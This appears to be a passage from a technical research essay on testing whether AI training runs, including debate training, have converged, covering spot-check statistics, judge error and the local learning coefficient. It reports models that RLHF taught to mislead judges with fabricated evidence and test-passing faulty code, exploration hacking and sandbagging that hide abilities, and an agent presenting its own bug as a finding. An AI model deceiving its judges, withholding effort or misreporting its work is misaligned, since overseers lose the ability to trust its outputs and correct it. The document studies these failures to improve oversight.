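n = 2.80² × 0.3076/0.02² ≈ 6,000

At three minutes per answer, reading 6,000 answers from each checkpoint would take 600 hours. With only 50 answers from each, the test would detect the improvement about 6% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate. About 45% of the time, the worse checkpoint would get at least as many answers right as the better one. So seeing no difference in a few dozen outputs from each checkpoint is almost no evidence that training has stopped helping.

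Paired comparison reduces the number. Both checkpoints answer the same questions, and the reader counts only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Very easy and very hard questions then drop out, because both checkpoints get the same result on them. If the checkpoints differ in this way on a share d of the questions, the number of questions needed is about

n = 2.80² × (d − 0.02²)/0.02²

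| Share of questions on which only one checkpoint is right | Questions needed |
| --- | --- |
| 30.8% (results unrelated) | 6,000 |
| 10% (6% gained, 4% lost) | 1,950 |
| 4% (3% gained, 1% lost) | 780 |

The top row matches the result of the unpaired test because pairing doesn't help if success on a question at one checkpoint is unrelated to success at the other. The lower rows are more realistic, since two checkpoints from the same run usually succeed and fail on many of the same questions, but even 780 questions is far more than most people would call a spot check. Karpathy recommends a similar comparison on a small scale, watching how a model's predictions on one fixed batch change during training.

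### Bad samples with a good loss, and the reverse

The quality of a model's samples can be unrelated to its loss. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* how this can happen in models that generate images. Such a model gives every possible image a probability (strictly, a probability density). The natural logarithm of that value for a real image is the model's log-likelihood for the image. In ordinary training, the loss is the negative log-likelihood averaged over many images.

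Let p be an excellent model and q a model that produces pure noise. A third model, m, uses q 99% of the time and p the rest of the time:

m(x) = 0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × q(x)

The second term can't be negative, so m(x) is at least 0.01 × p(x). Taking logarithms gives

ln m(x) ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100

Since ln 100 is about 4.61, the mixture's log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats worse than the excellent model's (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). Yet 99 out of 100 images the mixture produces are noise. The log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats even on images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a difference of 4.61 would go unnoticed in the loss, but a spot check would immediately reveal the noise.

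A model can also fail in the opposite way, by storing its training images and reproducing them with imperceptible noise. Its samples look perfect, but it gives new images an extremely low probability, so its loss on held-out data is very high. Theis and colleagues then combine the two ideas by using the stored images in place of q. The resulting model produces realistic images at least 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood is within 4.61 nats of the excellent model's. They conclude that sample quality and log-likelihood are largely independent for high-dimensional data.

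Readers can't easily detect memorisation by looking at outputs. Researchers used to check for it by printing each sample next to the most similar training image, but Theis and colleagues found that shifting an image by two pixels could change which training image was most similar. Lack of variety is also hard to see. If a model could produce only 10,000 different outputs, all equally likely, a sample of 50 would contain no repeats about 88% of the time. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) gives the same warning about an automatic score that closely matched people's visual judgements, because the score also depended mostly on how the samples looked.

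Sample quality and likelihood are not completely independent. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with better likelihoods produced samples that people more often mistook for real images. The experiment used small image patches and models that all had the same training objective. Checkpoints from one run also share an objective, so their samples and loss may well improve together. Samples would then be a rough guide to whether the model has improved, but they still wouldn't show whether it has finished improving.

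The bound also holds for language models, but the 99% figure is misleading there. For documents of 1,000 tokens, a loss of 4.61 nats is only 0.0046 per token, about as small as the improvement in the last tenth of a long pretraining run. The mixture would write mostly noise without a prompt, but people nearly always give a language model one. Suppose the noise is tokens chosen at random from 100,000, while the good model typically gives the actual token a probability of 14%. After a single token of ordinary text, the odds that the text came from the good model rise from 1:99 to about 140:1. From then on, nearly all of the mixture's predictions come from the good model, and its answer to the prompt would look fine.

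A milder version of the problem does apply to prompted models. Suppose a model picks a nonsensical token 0.1% of the time. By the same reasoning, this raises the loss by at most −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 per token, which is as much as changing the random seed changed it in the experiments of Luo and colleagues. But 63% of the model's 1,000-token answers would contain at least one such token. A reader would notice the problem quickly, unless the developers generated the sample with a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, as they often do.

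None of this carries over directly to debate training, which trains the model to increase a return and has no likelihood to compare with the samples. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for the outputs it samples, so a policy that produced noise 99% of the time would have a low return. But this means reasonable-looking outputs add less evidence to a reward curve than to a pretraining loss. If the reward depends on what a judge finds convincing, a second reader with similar tastes will mostly agree with the judge.

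### When training changes what readers accept

So far the reader has made no mistakes. Real judges reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. If a judge accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, a model with accuracy a gets an approval rate of

s × a + f × (1 − a)

Each percentage point of accuracy gained then raises approval by only s − f percentage points. With s = 90% and f = 30%, the improvement in accuracy from 80% to 82% raises approval from 78.0% to 79.2%, and detecting it takes about 18,000 answers per checkpoint instead of 6,000.

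More answers can fix that problem as long as s and f stay the same, but not if training itself changes f. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for such a change when leading models were far weaker than today's. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that imitates people's approval. The team applied it to two models with 7 billion weights each and asked people to judge answers from before and after that training.

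In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers from a freelancing website, who could see the passage and had three minutes per question. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience programming in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The judges didn't know which version of the model they were reading, earned more for correct verdicts and never saw the same question twice. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

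The reading task used two rewards. One was built to match the judgments of people who had evaluated answers to such questions without a time limit, and the other to match the judgments of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, a model received the reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

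| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, specialised judges | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance. They did make an effort, using their full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the programs from after training.

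Training had made the models' errors harder to spot, though nobody had asked the models to hide them. On the reading task, both versions invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the fabrications more convincing. Faulty programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, all of which the programs could pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's, but it was the only one of the two to pass every test the judges wrote.

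When Wen, Zhong and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself. They point out that developers can usually tell from a few examples that a model is performing badly, but that a spot check might fail here because wrong answers could mislead developers too.

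The experiment covered two tasks and used small models and hurried judges, so its error rates don't apply to today's systems. But the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on those details. In the 2026 debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the generator trained without a critic also became less accurate as it learned to persuade its judge. A spot check by that judge would have shown steady improvement.

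### Automated judges

Since people are slow and make mistakes, developers increasingly use a language model to judge outputs. The model may judge some complex work better than people do. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of academic articles with reviews that well-paid human experts had written and that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure King and Worthington could construct.

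Other comparisons they cite are less one-sided. Human reviewers of 119 articles for *BMJ Open* made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. But when two editors at a cardiology journal read reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews AI had written, they rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

Agreement with experts is a more direct measure of a judge. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a short research note, reports that an automated grader agreed with human experts on the quality of complex work 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another. Both figures were highest for weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a person's. Judges are therefore least reliable when the outputs are good, which is when developers most want to know whether a model is still improving. The grader, which was based on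 OpenAI's GPT-5, also agreed less with the experts when it assessed strong OpenAI models.

A model's bias towards its own work doesn't seem to disappear as models improve. Jinming Yang and colleagues examined 20 models in 2026 and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more capable models were no less biased, and sometimes more so.

The cause is uncertain. Part of the effect could be that a model's own answers really are better, but *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites work in which models' bias towards their own judgements, and those of related models, remained after researchers accounted for quality. Models might also favour whatever is familiar, or rate a certain style highly and so both write in it and reward it. In each case, an automated judge is a poor choice for checking a model from its own family. Scores rise without any real improvement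 if training moves the model towards the judge's style, and real improvement can look like a plateau if training moves it away.

Automated judges can also misread a bug. The research group Epoch AI tests leading models on tasks from its own work. In one round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The same bug flattened Verma's reward curve, and a spot check should catch it. A person who opened a few of the empty answers would probably have suspected the setup. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so newer models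 may well make similar mistakes.

### When the model knows more than the judge

As a model improves, its obvious mistakes tend to disappear first, so a growing share of the remaining ones are too subtle for even an unbiased judge to recognise.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the judge spots eight of the errors. The judge accepts the other 92 answers, of which two (2.2%) are wrong. After more training, only four of 100 answers are wrong, but the judge spots just one of them. The judge now accepts 99 answers, of which three (3.0%) are wrong. The error rate the judge sees has dropped from 8% to 1%, while the true rate has dropped only from 10% to 4%, and an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than before.

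Suppose further training reduces the number of wrong answers from four to two, and both remaining errors are too subtle for the judge to notice. The judge sees only the last noticeable fault disappear. From then on, every sample looks clean whether the model keeps improving, stops improving or gets worse in ways the judge can't recognise, so a spot check of any size can't provide evidence about convergence.

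The debate safety case concerns outputs that people can't reliably judge unaided, so a human reader can't be expected to recognise subtle errors in what the debaters write. Checking that outputs are "roughly reasonable" makes sense as a test for broken training, which takes much less expertise to recognise. Buhl and colleagues set the standard at about the level a human reader could apply.

A reader could check a sample of the small claims that debates end with and find that the debaters argue about them sensibly. But a transcript can't show whether the debaters are at a local equilibrium, because that depends on how a slightly different debater would have played, and the transcript contains only the moves these two made.

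## Combining the two signals, and stronger tests of convergence

The debate safety case sketch offers a flat curve and reasonable outputs together as one item of evidence. For simplicity, it treats every claim as either true or false. Buhl and colleagues say that a real safety case should preferably use probabilities, and that independent arguments could add up to a decent case even if each has flaws. A calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly these two signals can support a claim of convergence.

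### An illustrative calculation

Suppose developers think a run is as likely as not to have reached a local optimum. If it has, a flat curve and reasonable-looking outputs each have probability 0.95. If it hasn't, their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8.

Each observation multiplies the odds of convergence by its likelihood ratio. For a flat curve the ratio is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58, and for reasonable outputs it is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. If the signals are independent, even odds rise to 1.58 × 1.19 = 1.88 to 1, a probability of 65%.

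| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of convergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat curve, reasonable outputs | 1.88 | 65% |
| Flat curve, outputs not checked | 1.58 | 61% |
| Flat curve, unreasonable outputs | 0.40 | 28% |
| Curve still falling, outputs not checked | 0.125 | 11% |
| Curve still falling, unreasonable outputs | 0.03 | 3% |

The two signals are much better for refuting convergence than for establishing it. Converged runs rarely have curves that are still falling, so a falling curve is strong evidence against convergence. But many unconverged runs also have flat curves and reasonable outputs. Even if every converged run passed both checks, passing them would raise the probability of convergence to only 68%.

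Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent both among converged runs and among unconverged ones. Suppose 60% of unconverged runs have a fault that always produces both signals, perhaps because the learning rate fell to almost zero after the outputs had become good. The other 40% are still visibly improving, and half of them produce reasonable outputs. Each signal is then as common among unconverged runs as before, but 60% of those runs show both, compared with 48% under independence. The probability of convergence after the spot check is therefore 60%, the same as with the flat curve alone.

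Dependence between the two signals can also help, because a spot check adds more evidence if it catches the runs whose curves flatten too early. It would have caught Gopalani and Hu's transformers, whose outputs were repetitive. With these numbers, at least 40% of unconverged runs must show both signals, so the probability that a run showing both has converged is at most 69%.

The next table changes one number at a time, again assuming independence.

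| Change | Probability after both signals |
| --- | --- |
| None | 65% |
| Converged runs have flat curves 99% of the time, not 95% | 66% |
| Unconverged runs have flat curves 95% of the time, not 60% | 54% |
| Unconverged runs have flat curves 10% of the time, not 60% | 92% |
| Unconverged runs have reasonable outputs 10% of the time, not 80% | 94% |
| The starting probability is 20%, not 50% | 32% |
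| The starting probability is 80%, not 50% | 88% |

The result is most sensitive to the starting probability and to how often unconverged runs pass the checks. For a long pretraining run, 60% is probably too low an estimate of how often an unconverged run's curve looks flat, because a power law looks flat on an ordinary plot long before the gains run out. How much a curve that seems to be still improving lowers the probability of convergence depends on how often converged runs produce such curves, which is assumed to be 5%. If noise raised that to 20%, such a curve would lower the probability to 33% instead of 11%.

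### Tests that rule out other explanations

Raising the probability of convergence from 65% to 95% requires further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10. If converged runs pass a new test 95% of the time, only about 9% of the unconverged runs that passed both earlier checks can pass it too. To be this selective, the test must rule out the most likely other explanations for the plateau.

| Test | Explanation it addresses | Extra cost |
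| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the run | The plateau is temporary | One more run's worth of computing to double the length |
| Restart from other seeds | The run had an unlucky start | One full run per seed |
| Change one part of the recipe | The recipe limits performance | Part of a run from saved weights, or a full run from scratch |
| Fine-tune on demonstrations | The model doesn't try the better behaviour | Little computing, but someone must supply the examples |
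| Compare with best-of-n sampling | Better behaviour is too rare for training to have reinforced it | n outputs per question and a way to score them |
| Train a fresh opponent | The current opponent is too weak | Possibly a sizeable share of the original run |

Continuing the run is the simplest of these. If the learning rate has already decayed, developers first have to raise it, then decay it again as in the decay-branch test. Under the re-fitted power law for pretraining, doubling the data lowers the loss 5.7 times as much as the last tenth of the run did. For the 70-billion-weight model at 1.4 trillion tokens, that is a drop of about 0.017, which is much easier to detect than the 0.003 drop over the last tenth.

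It's harder to say how long to wait for a sudden improvement. As a rough guess, suppose that a temporary plateau has a 50% chance of ending before its current length doubles. Each doubling without improvement then doubles the odds of convergence. One doubling raises the probability of convergence from 65% to 79%, and reaching 95% requires a plateau about ten times its original length. Some plateaus last much longer than that. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, a right answer that started with a probability of 0.0001 took about 10,000 units of time to become likely. A run of 1,000 units would still look almost flat after three doublings, at 8,000 units.

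Restarting training with several new seeds can reveal a better optimum that the original run missed. If one run in ten would reach it, five new runs would all miss it 59% of the time, and a 95% chance of reaching it takes about 29 runs. Restarts are also more limited in reinforcement learning on language models. Debate training would start from a pretrained model, so a new seed would change the random choices made during training but not the starting weights, unless the developers repeated the pretraining too. Runs can also give similar results because they have all paused at the same stage. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that small transformers went through similar stages of learning with different seeds.

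When developers change one part of the recipe, what they learn depends on where the new run starts. If it starts from the plateaued weights, keeps the same objective and improves through small updates, the old weights were probably not at a local optimum. BroRL got this result by increasing the number of attempts per problem. If the new run starts from scratch and ends higher, the old run may still have reached a local optimum that wasn't the best one. Better data changes the objective, so an improvement doesn't show whether the old run had reached a local optimum or whether a better one existed. If the change doesn't help, that is only weak evidence of convergence, because another change might help and because a better recipe can look worse at first, as ScaleRL's larger batches did.

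Fine-tuning on demonstrations doesn't depend on what the model tries. In the earlier one-weight example, the right answer started with a probability of 0.001 and became likely over a hundred times sooner when the model was trained on it directly instead of on rewards. If a short period of fine-tuning raises the return, the reward had plateaued below the best the model could do. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that reward can stay flat even when a model has the ability, and that fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovers it. They call this test only a sense check because full demonstrations may not be available in practice.

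Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out an existing ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that two kinds of fine-tuning brought the accuracy of a test model made to hide an ability to 39% and 28%, while putting five examples in the prompt brought it to 58%. If a debater argues better than people do, there may also be nobody who can write better arguments for it to learn from.

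Best-of-n sampling takes n outputs for each question and keeps the one with the highest score. If the best of 64 is much better than the average output, the model can already produce better outputs, and more training might make them common. But a gap can also appear when there is nothing to learn. A model that guesses at random on questions with four options has a 99% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts. Noisy scores also create a gap, since the best of 16 equally good outputs scores about 1.8 standard deviations above average by luck alone. Rescoring the winning output independently removes the part of the gap caused by noise. A small gap doesn't prove that training has converged either, because a model's own samples can't reveal a better strategy that it never tries.

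Training a fresh opponent against a frozen player estimates the player's exploitability, and this method uncovered weaknesses in KataGo that self-play had missed. For debate, Buhl and colleagues propose a version that takes less compute: keep training the existing estimator while the prover stays fixed. If the prover's reward doesn't fall significantly, they would count that as evidence that the prover wasn't exploration hacking.

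This version could miss the problem it is meant to find. Suppose a prover could secure a payoff of 0.0039 but earns only 0.0020 because it withholds its best arguments. If the estimator is already playing as well as it can, further training does not help it, so the prover's reward stays at 0.0020 and the prover passes the test. Finding the withheld arguments would require training a new prover, and the new prover's gains would count only if they lasted after the estimator adapted.

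### The local learning coefficient

Pfau's hope for a test that perturbs the weights draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Its central measure for a trained network is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Around a local minimum, consider all nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region is, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, proportional to

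ε^λ

where λ is the LLC. For the loss w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. For w⁴ it runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller narrows the region 100 times for w² but only 10 times for w⁴. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. The curvature at the minimum is zero both for w⁴ and for a weight with no effect, so the LLC separates two cases that the Hessian can't.

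Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling:

1. Start at the trained weights and make many small moves. Each move combines a step down the loss, a pull back towards the starting weights and some random noise.
2. Average the loss over the settings visited.
3. Subtract the loss at the starting weights and multiply by nβ. Here n is the number of training examples, and β sets how strongly the loss holds the weights in place against the noise.

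With no pull, the average loss for w² is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4. Both estimates match the values calculated from the volumes.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, simplified networks whose learning coefficients are known exactly. The estimates were accurate in networks with up to 100 million weights. No one has yet proved that the sampling works in general. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain that existing guarantees rely on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks. But they compared five sampling methods on deep linear networks and found that sampling can still recover useful information about the loss near the starting weights.

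Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied the method to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the LLC with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of rounding levels a model needed increased linearly with its estimated LLC, and a linear fit explained 98% of the variation. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 GPU, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

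The absolute LLC values are less trustworthy. Urdshals and colleagues got LLCs in the hundreds for networks with millions to billions of weights, which they consider unrealistic, and the values changed with β, although in theory they shouldn't. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model measured with the same settings. The LLC rose smoothly throughout training in all but the three smallest models.

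#### Why the LLC can't establish convergence

The definition assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, but a test of convergence has to determine whether they are. The estimator returns a number even when they are not. The loss w² − 0.01y forms a valley with no minimum, yet with nβ = 30 and a pull of strength 1, the estimate is about 0.40, which looks ordinary. If the valley floor is ten times as steep, the estimate is about −8.5, because the samples drift to weights with a lower loss.

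A negative estimate is therefore a warning. Lau and colleagues list weights that are not near a local minimum as one cause, though the samples can also move from a minimum into a better region nearby. They suggest a stronger pull as one remedy, but this can hide a slope. With a pull of 300 and nβ = 30, the values Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia, the estimate for the steeper valley is about +0.05. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough pull, so a stable estimate doesn't show that the weights are near a minimum either.

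A pull that is too weak causes other problems. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied the Pythia model with 1 billion weights at 154 checkpoints. With the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflected little except the pull. They solved this by limiting how far the samples could go and measuring how much the predictions differed from the checkpoint's. That difference is zero at the checkpoint, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum by construction. This suits their study of how parts of the network develop, but the measurement would look valid whether or not training had converged.

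Tracking the LLC over time is more informative. If it is still rising when the loss looks flat, the model is probably still changing. Once it stops rising, the evidence is again ambiguous, because a flat point in the LLC curve may only be a boundary between stages of learning. Hoogland and colleagues mark stage boundaries this way and found five stages in a language model with 3 million weights.

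### Exploration guarantees

None of these measurements of nearby weights can show that a model has tried the strategies that would earn it the most reward. The safety case therefore also requires exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on much reward. Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in this framing because nobody has to define or detect scheming, only missed reward. One of the six approaches they propose is the further training of the estimator against a fixed prover. Another applies best-of-n sampling to a separate model that the developers trust, to estimate the minimum exploration the debater should be capable of. A weaker trusted model could miss strategies that only the debater can find, so this estimate would not be a full guarantee.

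The other four would establish different things:

- A model trained to predict the benefits of exploration would show whether any valuable options remain.
- A formal explanation of the network's internal workings would show whether the plateau more likely reflects an equilibrium or a failure to explore.
- An analysis based on singular learning theory would show whether some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on the reward, which could indicate exploration hacking.
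- Experiments on test models would show whether exploration hacking is unlikely in a model of this kind, for example because known countermeasures work.

Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a robust guarantee "a major gap" and expect closing it to require new techniques for looking inside models. They also point out that a guarantee is much less useful if the reward is unreliable, since more exploration could then lead to worse behaviour.

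Work based on singular learning theory has made its clearest advances in theory. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the LLC to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to more complex ones with low regret. In a small grid world, regret fell in sharp steps while the LLC rose. A flat stretch between two steps would be another plateau that ends in improvement, but the theory doesn't yet provide a way to recognise the final plateau in a system as large as a language model.

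Susceptibilities measure how a model's internal structure responds to small changes in its training data. *Patterning* (2026) uses them to connect data with structure, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies them to a reward model with 9 billion weights to reduce its biases. This shows that the measurements are feasible in fairly large models. Using them as an exploration guarantee would be harder, because the data that matters might demonstrate a strategy nobody has thought of.

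Experiments on test models have produced some encouraging results, but it's unclear how far they apply beyond those models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of deliberate underperformance, had some success in using training to bring out hidden abilities. It warns that an ability may be easier to bring out in models built to hide it behind a password than in a model that underperforms because of its own goals. With only ten test models and one team of investigators, the study couldn't estimate how reliably its methods detect underperformance, so a safety case couldn't take a likelihood ratio from it.
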